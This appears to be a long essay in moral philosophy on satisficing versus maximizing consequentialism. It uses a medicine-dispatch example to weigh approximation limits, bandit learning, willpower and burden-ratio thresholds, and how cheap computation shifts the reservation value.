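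Researchers can now place this boundary exactly for more problems. In October 2026, OpenAI proved the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that this makes many optimization problems NP-hard to approximate even slightly better than one of the main approximation techniques already does. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, lists a direct proof for a related problem, Vertex Cover. Suppose the dispatcher wants to station mechanics in as few towns as possible, so that every road has a mechanic at one end or the other. She can check the roads one at a time and, whenever a road has no mechanic at either end, put one at both. She uses at most twice as many mechanics as necessary, because the roads where she does this share no towns and each needs at least one mechanic. Guaranteeing any fixed factor below two is NP-hard.

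For the general travelling salesman problem, no fixed standard of closeness makes the task easier. The aim is to visit every town once and return to the start by the shortest route. Suppose a program promised a route no more than ten times as long as the shortest, whatever the distances. Take 20 towns, and enter a distance of 1 for each pair that has a road between them and 1,000 for each pair that doesn't. If there is a round trip that uses only real roads, its length is 20. The program would then have to find a route no longer than 200, which can't include a missing road. It would therefore reveal whether such a round trip exists, which is an NP-complete problem. A larger number than 1,000 would defeat a weaker promise in the same way. So guaranteeing any ratio at all is as hard as finding the best route, as Yadav, Hsu and colleagues (2022) note in *How Well Can Humans Approximate Optimality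 in Computationally Hard Problems?*

Real roads are easier to work with, because going directly from one town to another is usually no longer than going through a third. When this always holds, a fast method from 1976 guarantees a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. A 2020 result lowered this factor by 1/10³⁶ (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026, *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?*). If the distances are straight lines on a map, a fast method can find a route within any fixed percentage of the shortest, although the work may increase steeply as that percentage shrinks.

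### Close to a best that nobody has found

Pettit objected that a satisficer with a comparative threshold would do all the maximizer's work and get a worse result. To know that her plan is within 5 per cent of the best, the dispatcher seems to need to find the best plan first.

But she only needs to know what the best plan cannot exceed. Suppose she loads deliveries in order of their value per kilogram. She has filled 900 of the truck's 1,000 kilograms with deliveries worth 100 in total, and the next delivery is too heavy to fit. It is worth 0.05 per kilogram, and nothing after it on the list is worth more per kilogram. Even if she could split deliveries, the last 100 kilograms would add at most 5, so no plan can be worth more than 105. Hers is worth 100, which is about 95.2 per cent of 105, so it is within 5 per cent of the best. The best plan might be worth 100, 103 or 105, and she doesn't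 have to find out which. (Percentages like these make sense only if the scale of value has a fixed zero.)

She can do something similar for routes. The shortest network of roads connecting all the clinics is easy to find. No round trip can be shorter than this network, because a round trip with one leg removed still connects all the clinics. If she drives each road in the network twice, taking shortcuts past clinics she has already visited, her trip is at most twice as long as the network. It is therefore at most twice as long as the best trip, and she can know this without computing the best trip's length.

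Pettit's charge still has force when the available bounds are poor. If the dispatcher can show only that no plan is worth more than 200, her plan worth 100 may be the best, but she can't tell whether it reaches even 60 per cent of the best. In the general travelling salesman problem, no fast method can always supply both a route and a bound within a fixed ratio of each other, since that would guarantee a route within that ratio of the best, which no fast method can do. An agent required to come within 5 per cent of the best may then succeed without knowing it. A satisficer can respond that this standard is a criterion of rightness and not a decision procedure. But maximizers can say the same about their standard, so the satisficer would lose the advantage of having one she can apply.

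### People with ninety seconds and ten cities

All these limits concern the worst case. Fortnow and Gasarch (2025) observe in *AI and Intro Theory* that, in practice, good tools can often solve or closely approximate many instances of NP-complete problems, including the travelling salesman problem. If the depot's software finds the best plan every morning in a few seconds, accepting a merely good one saves almost no computation.

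The worst case might also be a poor guide to how well people do on ordinary problems. Yadav, Hsu, the economist Peter Bossaerts and their colleagues tested this with 24 volunteers aged 18 to 35. Each volunteer tried 24 instances of each of three problems, all with ten cities, and had 90 seconds per instance. One problem was to find the quickest path between two cities within a budget. The other two were travelling salesman problems, one with straight-line distances and one with travel times drawn at random. The volunteers built their routes by clicking on cities on a screen. The experimenters scrambled the cities' positions and told the volunteers so, so they couldn't just follow the shape of the map.

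The volunteers earned up to a dollar per instance, depending on how close they came to the best solution. Their score was the length of the best route divided by the length of theirs, so a perfect route scored 1. The experimenters left out the 6 per cent of attempts that ran out of time.

| Problem | Closeness that a fast method can guarantee | Average score | Attempts that found the best |
|---|---|---|---|
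| Quickest path within a budget | Any, with a moderate increase in work | 0.87 | 56% |
| Round trip, straight-line distances | Any, but the work may increase steeply | 0.83 | 4% |
| Round trip, random travel times | None | 0.69 | 4% |

The volunteers found the best route equally rarely in both kinds of round trip, but came much closer to it when the distances were straight lines. Their score of 0.83 on those trips corresponds to a route about 20 per cent longer than the shortest, and their score of 0.69 on the other kind to one about 45 per cent longer. A good enough route was therefore easier to find in the straight-line problem. Yadav and colleagues conclude that people's rules of thumb can't generally be relied on to come close to the best solution.

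However, complexity theory doesn't directly explain this result. The theory concerns how the work increases with many more cities, while ten cities allow only 181,440 round trips, which a computer can check almost at once. Yadav and colleagues suggest that people approach these problems in such varied ways that their choices partly resemble random ones. A randomly chosen round trip would have scored 0.55 on average with straight-line distances and 0.37 with random travel times. Relative to these scores, the volunteers eliminated about 61 per cent of the error in the first case and 51 per cent in the second. Much of the difference between their scores on the two problems therefore arises because a careless route scores lower when travel times are random.

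The result for the budget problem is harder to interpret. Volunteers found the best path much more often than the best round trip, and the theory doesn't explain this difference, since all three problems are NP-hard. But in 19 of the 24 budget instances the best path was only three cities long, whereas a round trip had to put all ten in order.

### Learning which option is good enough

Sometimes the dispatcher can find out how good an option is only by trying it. Suppose she chooses one of several routes each week, and each route delivers the medicine on time with a fixed probability that she doesn't know. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem. They measure her loss by regret, which here is how many fewer on-time deliveries she can expect than someone who used the best route from the start.

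If she knows nothing about the probabilities beforehand and wants to do well whatever they are, her regret must grow without limit, at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of weeks. A few unlucky trips could have made the best route look bad, so she has to keep retrying routes she has nearly given up on.

In *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015) changed the aim in two ways. Their agent has a threshold for the average reward and counts only shortfalls below it as losses. She can also decide how confident she needs to be that an option meets the threshold. She never stops exploring if she demands certainty, but if 95 per cent confidence is enough, she can settle on a set of acceptable options after a finite time, and her total loss stays finite. The number of trials she needs grows in proportion to 1/ε², where ε is the gap she has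 to detect, so halving the gap between two routes means she needs about four times as many trials. But this measure can understate her losses, because it records no further loss once she is confident enough, even if she is wrong.

Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, got a finite total with the ordinary measure of regret. Their agent gives each option a score of

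n(E − R)

where n is the number of times she has tried it, E is its average reward so far and R is her threshold, and she always picks the option with the highest score. Suppose one route has succeeded on 6 trips out of 10 and another on 3 out of 5. With a threshold of 0.7, their scores are −1 and −0.5, so she tries the second route, about which she knows less. With a threshold of 0.5, the scores are 1 and 0.5, and she stays with the first route, which has the longer record. She explores when she is dissatisfied and sticks with what she knows when she is satisfied.

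Tamatsukuri and Takahashi show that this agent eventually always chooses an option above the threshold, if there is one. If R lies halfway between the best option and the second best, her regret also remains finite. Suppose there are two routes, which succeed 80 and 60 per cent of the time, and her threshold is 0.7. Each trip on the worse route tends to lower that route's score, and each trip on the better route tends to raise its score. The chance of a mistake falls so quickly that the expected number of mistakes is finite. By their formula, she can expect to take the worse route at most about 24 times, losing about five deliveries, however many years she continues. The proof relies on approximations, as they acknowledge in a footnote, but their simulations support it.

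This is hard to reconcile with Reverdy and colleagues, who derived a logarithmic minimum for any agent who demands certainty, including one who knows her threshold. They took that minimum from a problem in which the agent must identify the best few options without a threshold. It probably doesn't apply to someone who knows that an average above 0.7 is enough, because she can compare each route with that figure instead of with the other routes.

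The regret stays finite only if the threshold is in the right place. With a threshold of 0.5, the dispatcher may settle on the route that succeeds 60 per cent of the time. She loses nothing by her own standard, but she misses about ten more deliveries a year than she would on the better route, for as long as she keeps using the worse one. With a threshold of 0.9, neither route is good enough, and she returns to the worse one about one week in four, indefinitely. To choose a threshold between 0.6 and 0.8, she needs to know roughly how good the two best routes are, which is much of what she was trying to find out.

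## Whether a good-enough standard can be set without arbitrariness

A threshold of 0.7 suited the dispatcher's two routes because it lay between their success rates. So far there is no similar reason for her usual minimum of ten days' supply, and a nurse whose clinic gets nine could fairly ask why the minimum isn't nine.

The question is awkward for consequentialists because consequences are only better or worse than one another. In *Deontic Pluralism and the Right Amount of Good*, Chappell sees nothing within consequentialism that favours drawing the line between right and wrong at any particular point on that scale. In 1985, this worry led Slote himself to develop scalar consequentialism, which ranks acts as better or worse without dividing them into right and wrong.

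Maximizers also draw a line between permissible and wrong acts, and theirs isn't obviously easier to defend. Chappell quotes Peter Railton's complaint that they draw it "infinitesimally below the very best action possible", and imagines someone in Utopia getting upset over a lost penny. Simplicity doesn't justify the maximizer's line, since a rule that forbade only the worst available act would be just as simple and nobody would accept it.

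### Four checks

A threshold isn't arbitrary merely because someone had to choose it. It is arbitrary if it depends on something that shouldn't matter, or if nobody can explain why it is where it is. That suggests four checks:

- Changing the scale should make no difference. Expected-value comparisons come out the same if we add a constant to every value or multiply every value by the same positive number, just as a day is equally warm in Celsius and in Fahrenheit.
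- Rearranging the list should make no difference. An option shouldn't become good enough because someone renames it, moves it up the list, or adds another option that nobody would choose.
- The threshold should respond to the stakes. An agent should have to do more when a great deal depends on it than when almost nothing does.
- Someone should be able to give a reason for putting the threshold there, and not somewhat higher or lower.

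Arbitrariness is different from vagueness. "Enough to last until the next truck" is a vague standard if the truck takes anywhere from eight to twelve days, but the reason for it is obvious. "Exactly 240 hours' supply" is precise, but there may be no reason for it. A depot needs some figure to work with, so it can make the vague standard exact by picking ten days from that range. Choosing ten over eleven is arbitrary, but the range isn't. A line also isn't objectionable just because it is sharp. Weber (2025) points out in *When Enough Is Not Enough* that a tiny difference in value can make an act wrong under classical utilitarianism too.

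### Fixed levels and percentages

The philosopher Thomas Hurka noticed that "good enough" could mean either above a fixed level or reasonably close to the best available. His *Satisficing and substantive values* describes where the two come apart. Suppose that one dispatcher aims for a fixed level of ten days' supply, and that another must achieve three quarters of the largest improvement she can make:

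| Days' supply now | Best achievable | Fixed level requires | Three quarters of the improvement requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 12 | 20 | 12 | 18 |

The two standards agree when the clinics are somewhat short. After a flood, when nobody can reach ten days, the fixed level is as strict as maximizing, and when the clinics are well stocked, it requires nothing.

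A standard of ten days' supply picks out the same plans whatever scale we use to value them, but a standard set as a percentage of the best plan's value depends on where the scale puts zero. Suppose the dispatcher's plan is worth 90 and the best is worth 100. Her plan achieves 90 per cent of the best and fails a 95 per cent standard. If we add 900 to every value, her plan is worth 990 out of 1,000, or 99 per cent, and passes, even though nothing at the clinics has changed.

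Using percentages of the possible improvement avoids this problem, because subtracting the starting point cancels the added 900. But somebody has to choose the starting point. Suppose that sending no truck is worth 0 and that repeating last week's plan is worth 80. A plan worth 90 achieves 90 per cent of the possible improvement over sending no truck, but only half of the possible improvement over repeating last week's plan. We could start from the worst available option instead, but that makes the standard depend on which options are listed. If the worst plan is worth 50, a plan worth 90 covers 80 per cent of the distance from worst to best. If someone then adds the option of wrecking the truck, worth −100, the same plan covers 95 per cent.

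A percentage standard also has the fault of permitting larger losses as the stakes rise. If an agent may fall short by 5 per cent, she may leave one person unsaved when 20 lives are at stake and 50 people unsaved when 1,000 are. Slater makes this objection to a satisficer who says that Mary may not pass over a "significantly" better option. If significance is measured as a share of the good done, Bob's life might count as significant when ten passengers are on the trolley but not when a thousand are.

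There can be a good reason to set a fixed threshold at a particular level if something in the world changes there. If the truck always returns on the tenth day, an eleventh day's stock goes unused. But a maximizer would also stop at ten days' stock, because adding more would do no good. A basic satisficer needs a reason to stop while more good is still available. Weber suggests that a fixed threshold might have a place in a theory of justice, where it could specify what each person has a basic claim to. That would support a minimum for every clinic, but it wouldn't explain why the dispatcher may ignore an improvement above the minimum that requires no sacrifice.

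### A limit on willpower

The good an act does is a poor guide to how hard it is, so Weber argues that a low threshold of value excuses people from easy acts that would do enormous good, while a high one makes them bear heavy burdens for very little good. In *Willpower Satisficing*, Chappell therefore sets the threshold by burden instead. Morality can require an agent to exert up to X units of willpower, and within that limit she must do as much good as possible. If she chooses to exert more, she must do as much good as she can with the willpower she uses.

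Chappell measures burdens by willpower because the same loss can be harder or easier to accept. In one of his examples, a man could save many lives by giving away a large part of his savings, which he has never considered doing. In another, the man has already set up the payment while sleepwalking, and has dreamed about it enough to get used to the idea. Letting the payment go through would cost him the same amount of money but take far less willpower.

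A change of scale doesn't affect this standard, since it only requires us to know which of two outcomes is better and which of two acts takes more willpower. There is also a reason for setting the standard where it is. People resent those who show too little concern for them, and a theory of blame should specify how much concern is enough. X is the willpower that an agent must be prepared to exert to show that much concern. It is higher for selfish people, who have more to overcome. If a selfish man becomes kinder and decent behaviour now takes him a quarter of the willpower it used to, his X also falls to a quarter, although he may be morally required to do the same acts.

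The scalar consequentialist Alastair Norcross objects that a line between right and wrong makes no difference to what anyone should want to happen. If Joe could give an extra $500 to an effective charity and Jane an extra $499, we should prefer Joe's gift even if Jane's would change her conduct from wrong to right. Chappell accepts this, but replies that the line can still determine whether Jane deserves blame. He also describes an alternative that draws the line where an agent's personal reasons become strong enough to outweigh her moral ones. Drawing it there would require a theory of how much each kind of reason weighs.

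In both cases, the reason for setting the threshold where it is comes from another theory, which has to give a definite answer. Chappell assumes that the theory of blame will give one, and thinks it helps that there is a natural break between blaming someone slightly and not blaming her at all. But he also allows our judgments about X to influence where we draw the line for blame. If we adjusted the theory of blame until it gave the X we wanted, it would no longer be an independent reason for that X.

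The larger problem is that a fixed limit ignores how much good is at stake. Chappell wrote that it should never be permissible to do only a little good when slightly more effort would do a huge amount. Slater's rescuer, who sacrifices her arms for one child and leaves the other because he has a cold, shows that a fixed limit doesn't rule this out. In Slater's general version, the situation is so demanding that the agent may do nothing. She could also spend five units of effort to produce ten units of good, or very slightly more effort to produce 10,000, and the limit permits all three options.

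Slater objected in 2020 that the same rule is too strict in other cases. Suppose a man doesn't have to take his mother out to lunch but decides to. The rule implies that he acts wrongly if he chooses his favourite restaurant when going to hers would take the same effort and produce slightly more total happiness.

Slater considers a revised rule that compares acts requiring roughly the same effort, so that a minor hardship such as a cold can't excuse doing less. Suppose a donor finds any gift from £50 to £99 about equally hard, but finds £100 noticeably harder. A gift of £50 would save one child, each extra penny would do a tiny amount of further good, and £100 would save two children. The revised rule requires her to give £99, but not the extra pound that would save the second child. A donor who thought in euros might notice the increase in difficulty at a different amount, so the verdict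 depends on how she happens to group her options. If she has to compare her options again from each new amount, the rule no longer stops at £99, but a series of small increases may then lead her to give away almost everything.

### A price for each unit of burden

Weber concludes that we should drop the limit and compare the good with the burden. For a more burdensome option a that does more good than b, he calculates

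(goodness of a − goodness of b) / (burden of a − burden of b)

The agent may not choose b if this ratio is high enough or if a better option is no more burdensome.

Suppose the required ratio is five treatments per hour of lost sleep. The dispatcher can stay up two more hours to improve her plan. If this would allow eight more treatments, the ratio is four and she may go to bed. If it would allow 12, the ratio is six and she must stay up. Adding 900 to the value of both plans doesn't change the result, because the calculation uses only the difference between them. If she counts minutes instead of hours, the required ratio becomes one treatment per 12 minutes, which is the same standard.

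The ratio takes better account of the stakes than a limit does. In one of Weber's cases, he has a spare bouquet that his elderly neighbour would mildly enjoy, but he would have to leave a comfortable chair and go out in bad weather to deliver it. Under Chappell's limit he must go, because the effort is small. In another case, an express train full of people is about to crush him, and he can save himself only by blowing it up. Dying surely exceeds any limit on burdens, yet he ought to let himself die. Under a suitable ratio, he may keep the flowers but may not destroy the train.

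Weber doesn't choose a suitable ratio, and says that we would have to consider many cases carefully. At a ratio of zero, the agent must accept any burden that improves the outcome at all, which is maximizing. As the required ratio increases, she may refuse more burdens. The explanation for choosing zero is that it gives her burdens the same weight as anyone else's. Choosing five treatments per hour would need an explanation too.

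Weber argues that the required ratio of good to burden should be constant. Even if every €50 gift saves a life and the first is obligatory, the twenty-first may not be, because each further €50 is usually harder to spare, so each gift does less good relative to its burden. Weber therefore thinks we don't need the "bulk discount" that Ulla Wessels proposed for people who have already given a lot.

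Mary's hatred of Bob remains a difficulty. Slater tested a similar ratio on a case in which she must lose her legs to reach either the gun or the sandbag, and hates Bob so much that going to the sandbag would take vastly more willpower. If the required ratio is above zero, however low, a strong enough hatred makes the sandbag too burdensome. This applies to Weber's version too, at least if burdens are efforts of will. Chappell's reply to malice is that an agent's limit rises as far as necessary for her to overcome it. But if Mary's limit rose far enough to cover both the loss of her legs and her hatred, she would have to go to the sandbag, while someone who didn't hate Bob could stay where she was.

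### A budget for computation

Chappell's limit on willpower can be adapted to computation, though neither Chappell nor Slater has proposed this. In the adapted version, an agent acts rightly if she does the best she can within a justified budget of computation, B. If she chooses to compute for longer, she must do the best she can with the computation she uses.

"The best she can" is most sensibly read as applying to the dispatcher's method. She should use the method that does best on average among those that need no more than B, which is close to Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality. Suppose instead that the phrase applied to the plan she chooses, and that B allows her to evaluate five plans. If she had to choose the best of the five she happened to examine, whether she acted rightly would depend on which plans were at the top of the list. Requiring the best plan that five evaluations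 could have found would amount to requiring the best plan of all, since a lucky search could have started with it, and she would not be excused for choosing a worse one because of her limited budget.

This version avoids the worst of Slater's cases. Once Mary has thought of both the gun and the sandbag, she needs no more computation to choose the sandbag, however much she hates Bob. The rescuer who knows about both children needs no more thought to save both. But neither can any longer use her own injuries as an excuse, because the budget excuses an agent only for what she failed to work out. For the same reason, the man who knows his mother's favourite restaurant has to take her there.

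Slater's recipe still works on options the agent hasn't examined. Suppose the dispatcher has used her five evaluations when a neighbouring depot proposes a plan that would probably prevent fifty deaths, and she would need one more evaluation to check it. A fixed B permits her to ignore the proposal, so B has to depend on what further computation is likely to achieve.

The computational version has an advantage here. Further search makes patients wait but may find a plan that helps them more, so the dispatcher can compare the two effects and extend B until the expected gain no longer exceeds the loss. Chappell can't extend X in the same way, because requiring every effort that does more good than harm would restore the demands he wanted to moderate. The dispatcher loses nothing by this change, since her only excuse for stopping was that further search would do more harm than good. But B then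 becomes the amount of computation her stopping rule recommends and no longer limits her independently.

### Thresholds that adapt to experience

Simon's chooser adjusts her threshold as she learns what she can get. In *Satisficing*, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) review more than sixty years of research on such rules. In one study, nearly all the used-car dealers started with a high price, kept it for a fixed period, and then lowered it, usually by a set amount, until the car sold. Dealers waited less time in densely populated areas with more competitors, where a car that hasn't sold quickly is more likely to be overpriced. Two almost identical cars at the same dealership could therefore have different prices just because one had been there longer.

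Simon put a more elaborate, computationally intensive kind of method in his appendix, and Artinger and colleagues mention work by the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler in connection with it.

An adaptive threshold can depend on the order of results. Suppose two dispatchers both start at 0.5, and after each delivery move their threshold halfway towards the result. One gets 0.9 and then 0.3, so her threshold rises to 0.7 and returns to 0.5. The other gets 0.3 and then 0.9, so hers falls to 0.4 and rises to 0.65. Both have had the same two results, but the first now accepts a plan worth 0.6 and the second rejects it. This is reasonable if conditions are changing, because recent deliveries are then a better guide to the next one, but the order is irrelevant if conditions are stable.

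Experience is evidence of what the dispatcher can achieve, so it is a good reason to lower a threshold after a flood. It is much weaker evidence of what the clinics need. A dispatcher whose depot has been short of medicine for years may come to regard four days' supply as normal, although patients need as much medicine as before. Companies seem to set targets in a similar way. Artinger and colleagues describe a study of news magazines whose publishers set targets mostly by their own past performance and looked at competitors mainly when close to bankruptcy. The clinics have more reason than a publisher's shareholders to object to targets set this way, because they can't go elsewhere.

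### Thresholds chosen by results

Another way to defend a threshold is to show that it works. Managers of airlines and clothing companies often treat customers as inactive if they haven't bought anything for nine months. Gigerenzer (2010) reports in *Moral Satisficing* that this rule predicted future purchases more accurately than a sophisticated statistical model. Artinger and colleagues describe another study, in which a rule for judging early-stage business ventures counted their good and bad features and compared the totals with thresholds. The rule was right 83 per cent of the time, against 79 per cent for a linear model.

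It seems odd that someone could predict better by ignoring information. Artinger and colleagues explain it by dividing a forecast's average squared error into three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise

A forecasting method's expected squared error is its squared bias plus its variance, plus noise that no method can remove. Bias is how far the method's forecasts are from the truth on average, and variance is how much they change with the particular data used to fit it. Suppose a simple rule for forecasting a clinic's demand has a bias of 3 boxes and a variance of 4, so its error before noise is 13. A detailed model with a bias of 1 and a variance of 20 has an error of 21. With four times as much data, both variances might fall to a quarter. The detailed model would then be more accurate, with an error of 6 compared with the simple rule's 10.

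In a comparison across 63 data sets, simple rules did well when there was little data but lost their advantage as the samples grew. Artinger and colleagues cite a study which found that a standard optimizing model would need about 250 years of share prices to do better than dividing money equally among 25 assets, and 500 years with 50 assets. Gigerenzer counts equal division as satisficing because he applies the word to any method that ignores information and doesn't compute an optimum. Artinger and colleagues don't, since an investor who divides her money equally neither searches nor sets a threshold. The investment result therefore supports simple methods, but not stopping at the first option that is good enough.

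Artinger and colleagues limit their conclusion to situations in which an agent can't foresee everything that might happen, or in which the problem is too hard to compute. Simple rules can do better than optimizing in those situations, but an agent who knows all the options, outcomes and probabilities, and has no need to search, does best to optimize.

Data can justify a precise threshold, but only for a given purpose. Researchers working with the Bank of England built a decision tree that immediately flags a bank as vulnerable if its leverage ratio is below 4.1 per cent. The tree can also flag a bank at each later question, so it misses fewer failing banks but raises more false alarms. Someone had to decide that missing a failing bank was worse than raising a false alarm. Similarly, a depot could use its old records to find out whether a minimum of eight, ten or twelve days would have prevented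 the most deaths, but not to decide how to compare a death with a hundred people left in pain.

Gigerenzer wants to explain how people behave in moral situations and help them reach their goals, not to tell them what their goals should be. One of his main examples is organ donation. Only about 28 per cent of Americans and 12 per cent of Germans had signed a donor card, although most approved of donation. In France and Austria, where people are donors unless they opt out, 99.9 per cent were potential donors. He thinks most people in all four countries followed the same rule, which is to do nothing if there is a default. In an online experiment, more than 80 per cent of Americans ended up as donors when that was the default, and about half as many when it wasn't. Because following the rule leads to opposite choices under different defaults, people can't use it to work out whether they should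 donate. Gigerenzer judges the defaults by their consequences when he recommends changing them to save thousands of lives a year.

Gigerenzer also argues that maximizing is a poor ideal even for people who can only approximate it. He relies on the theory of the second best, an economic theorem from 1956. If one condition for the best outcome can't hold, satisfying more of the remaining conditions may make things worse. This is a serious warning to a dispatcher who copies part of an optimal method and guesses the rest. But we can call the result worse only if we can rank outcomes, and a maximizing criterion of rightness requires only that ranking.

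### The threshold derived from expected value

The reservation value, at which the expected gain from one more evaluation equals its cost, does better on these checks than most of its rivals:

| Standard | Unaffected by scale | Unaffected by the list | Responds to the stakes | Reason for its location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed level | Yes | Yes | No | Only if something changes there |
| Percentage of the best | No | Yes | In the wrong direction | None given |
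| Limit on willpower | Yes | Yes | Not just above the limit | A theory of blame |
| Ratio of good to burden | Yes | Yes | Yes | None given |
| Adaptive threshold | Depends on how it adapts | No, if order matters | Only to what is attainable | Evidence of what is attainable |
| Threshold chosen by results | Yes | Usually | If the goal does | Success at a given goal |
| Reservation value | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Gain equals cost |

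At the depot, the best plan allowed 500 more treatments than the worst, so the threshold of 0.8 meant accepting any plan that allowed at least 400 more than the worst. If we add 900 to every value, the threshold becomes 1,300 and the same plans pass. If the best plan allowed 5,000 more treatments than the worst, and each evaluation still left ten patients untreated, the threshold would rise from 80 per cent of the range to about 94 per cent.

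The list can affect an agent's threshold in one way. Suppose someone doubles the list by adding worthless plans that the agent can't recognise without evaluating them. Half her evaluations are now wasted, and her threshold falls from 0.8 to about 0.72. This drop isn't arbitrary, because good plans have become harder to find. If she could recognise the worthless plans at a glance, she would skip them and keep her threshold at 0.8.

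A maximizer set this threshold, so there is a reason for where it falls. A basic satisficer can't use that reason, because it applies only while finding a better plan would require more search.

Chappell would use the two kinds of standard for different questions. He thinks consequentialists should maximize when they ask what they have most reason to do, and satisfice when they ask what they are obliged to do, where failing in an obligation means deserving blame. Suppose the dispatcher stops at a plan worth 0.75 when she should have held out for 0.8, giving up 25 treatments on average. Stopping below the reservation value was a mistake, but the clinics need a second threshold to decide whether they may blame her for it. The computation required is only part of what they would have to consider in setting that threshold.

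## What becomes of the standard when computation is very cheap

A dispatcher who gets a faster computer has less justification for stopping her search early. Her reservation value is the value at which the expected gain from one more evaluation equals its cost, so it rises when that cost falls. Suppose the cost falls a hundredfold, from 0.02 to 0.0002. If her reservation value then rises almost to the value of the best plan, computational satisficing becomes nearly the same as maximizing. Whether it rises that far depends on how the values of the available plans are distributed.

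### Three distributions

When values are uniform between 0 and 1, the threshold is 1 − √(2c), which rises from 0.8 to 0.98. The depot's best plan allows 500 more treatments than its worst, so the most by which an acceptable plan can fall short of the best drops from 100 treatments to ten. The dispatcher evaluates 50 plans on average instead of five, but the total value she loses to searching falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

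Some searches have no ceiling. In an exponential distribution with mean 1, the probability that an option is worth more than x is e^(−x). Most options are worth less than 1, but a few are worth much more. An option beats r with probability e^(−r), and when it does, it beats r by 1 on average, however high r is. The threshold is therefore the r at which

e^(−r) = c, so r = ln(1/c)

When the price of an evaluation, c, falls from 0.02 to 0.0002, the threshold rises from 3.9 to 8.5. A fraction c of the options meet the threshold, so the searcher needs 1/c evaluations on average. That is 50 at the old price and 5,000 at the new one, so her expected spending is 1 in both cases.

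A Pareto distribution has even more extreme values. With a minimum of 1 and a tail index of 2, an option beats r with probability 1/r², and when it does, it beats r by r on average. The expected gain is therefore 1/r, which equals c when r is 1/c, so the threshold rises from 50 to 5,000. The searcher needs 1/c² evaluations on average, so her expected spending is also 1/c and rises by the same amount.

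To see what this means in hours, suppose that delay is the only cost, and that an evaluation used to take half an hour and now takes 18 seconds:

| Distribution | Threshold | Evaluations | Spending on search | Time spent searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.8 → 0.98 | 5 → 50 | 0.1 → 0.01 | 2.5 hours → 15 minutes |
| Exponential | 3.9 → 8.5 | 50 → 5,000 | 1 → 1 | 25 hours → 25 hours |
| Pareto | 50 → 5,000 | 2,500 → 25 million | 50 → 5,000 | 52 days → 14 years |

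Of these cases, the permitted shortfall shrinks towards zero only in the uniform one, and it shrinks slowly, because the cost per draw has to fall to a quarter to halve it. Other distributions with a maximum value behave similarly. In an example from Ortega and Braun, the possible values are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, with 10 the rarest, and each draw costs 0.02. A searcher who fixes the number of draws in advance does best with about 35, which gives her a roughly even chance of drawing at least one 10. At 0.0002 per draw, she does best with about 240 and would find a 10 almost 99 per cent of the time.

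In the exponential case, each further hundredfold fall in the price adds 4.6 to the threshold. The searcher now accepts only one option in 5,000 instead of one in 50. But there is no best option for her to get closer to, so whenever she stops searching, she knows that better options exist.

In the Pareto case, cheaper computation is a reason to search for longer. No truck can wait 14 years, but the model might suit someone looking for a new drug, if a few candidates are worth thousands of times more than the rest. Cheaper computation also makes the searcher depend on knowledge she is unlikely to have. Suppose the distribution is as she believes, except that some unnoticed limit caps every option's value at 1,000. At the old price of computation, her threshold should have been 48 instead of 50, so the mistake hardly mattered. At the new price it should be 833, but she holds out for 5,000,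 which no option can reach, and so she never stops.

Plans for a depot are closest to the uniform case, because the truck's load and the number of patients limit how good a plan can be. If nothing else changed, a fast enough computer would leave the dispatcher with almost no permission to settle for less than the best plan.

### What a faster computer doesn't change

Ten more yes-or-no choices multiply the number of plans by 1,024, so a dispatcher who checks every plan can handle only about ten more choices with a computer a thousand times faster. At a billion plans per second, a computer needs about a second for 30 clinics and a day for 46. One a thousand times faster could handle 56 clinics in a day. For the 8,320 choices in Sierra Leone, the number of seconds required has 2,496 digits, and the faster computer would reduce that to 2,493 digits.

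A faster computer helps more when the method's work grows slowly with the number of choices. Suppose a computer can now handle 100 choices in the time available. If the work grows as 2ⁿ, where n is the number of choices, a computer a thousand times faster can handle about 110. If the work grows as 2 to the power √n, it can handle about 400, and if the work grows as n³, it can handle 1,000. How much a faster computer helps therefore depends partly on which problems the dispatcher has to solve and whether they stay the same size, because a depot that can plan for 110 clinics may soon be asked to serve 150.

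Faster computers also don't shorten the wait for information from other people. Suppose the dispatcher spends 24 minutes of each half-hour evaluation on calculation and six minutes waiting for a driver to report on the roads. If the calculation becomes a hundred times faster, an evaluation still takes more than six minutes. The loss from each evaluation falls from 0.02 to about 0.004, and her threshold rises to 0.91, not 0.98. Even an infinitely fast computer would leave it at 0.91. If patients are going home untreated while she waits, she still has a reason to accept a plan that falls 45 treatments short of the best.

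The value an agent gives up by using computation on one problem also depends on what else it could do with that computation. Suppose an agent can evaluate 5,000 options, with values distributed exponentially with mean 1. If it has only one problem, the last evaluation adds about 0.0002 to the expected value of its best option. If it has 100 equally important problems and gives each of them 50 evaluations, the last one on each adds about 0.02. If an agent's computing power and number of problems both grow a hundredfold, it therefore gives up as much as before by using an evaluation on any one problem, and should keep the same threshold. A consequentialist with a powerful computer is unlikely to run out of problems to work on, such as disease, hunger and bad roads.

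Finally, computation can't answer some questions. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually finish. More often, the dispatcher lacks information. If her evidence supports only a 0.75 probability that a bridge is open, she can't find out whether it is open today by doing a billion more calculations. She also can't use them to work out how to compare pain relief with safe childbirth, or whether her measure of value is the right one. She should stop deliberating when more thought can't improve her choice, even if it would take no time or effort.

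Sometimes she may be unable to assign probabilities. Some decision theorists would then advise her to choose the plan that gives every clinic ten days' supply under the widest range of conditions. This rule uses a threshold, and she would have no reason to abandon it if she had a faster computer. But if another plan would do at least as well in every possible condition and better in some, she should prefer it even without probabilities.

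### When every option has a better one

An agent may know all its options and how they rank, and still have no best option. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes Pollock's 1983 puzzle about EverBetter Wine, which keeps improving forever. Its owner would always do better to drink it a day later. Maximizing consequentialism therefore forbids drinking the wine on any day, and it also forbids never drinking it, because that is worse than drinking it on any day.

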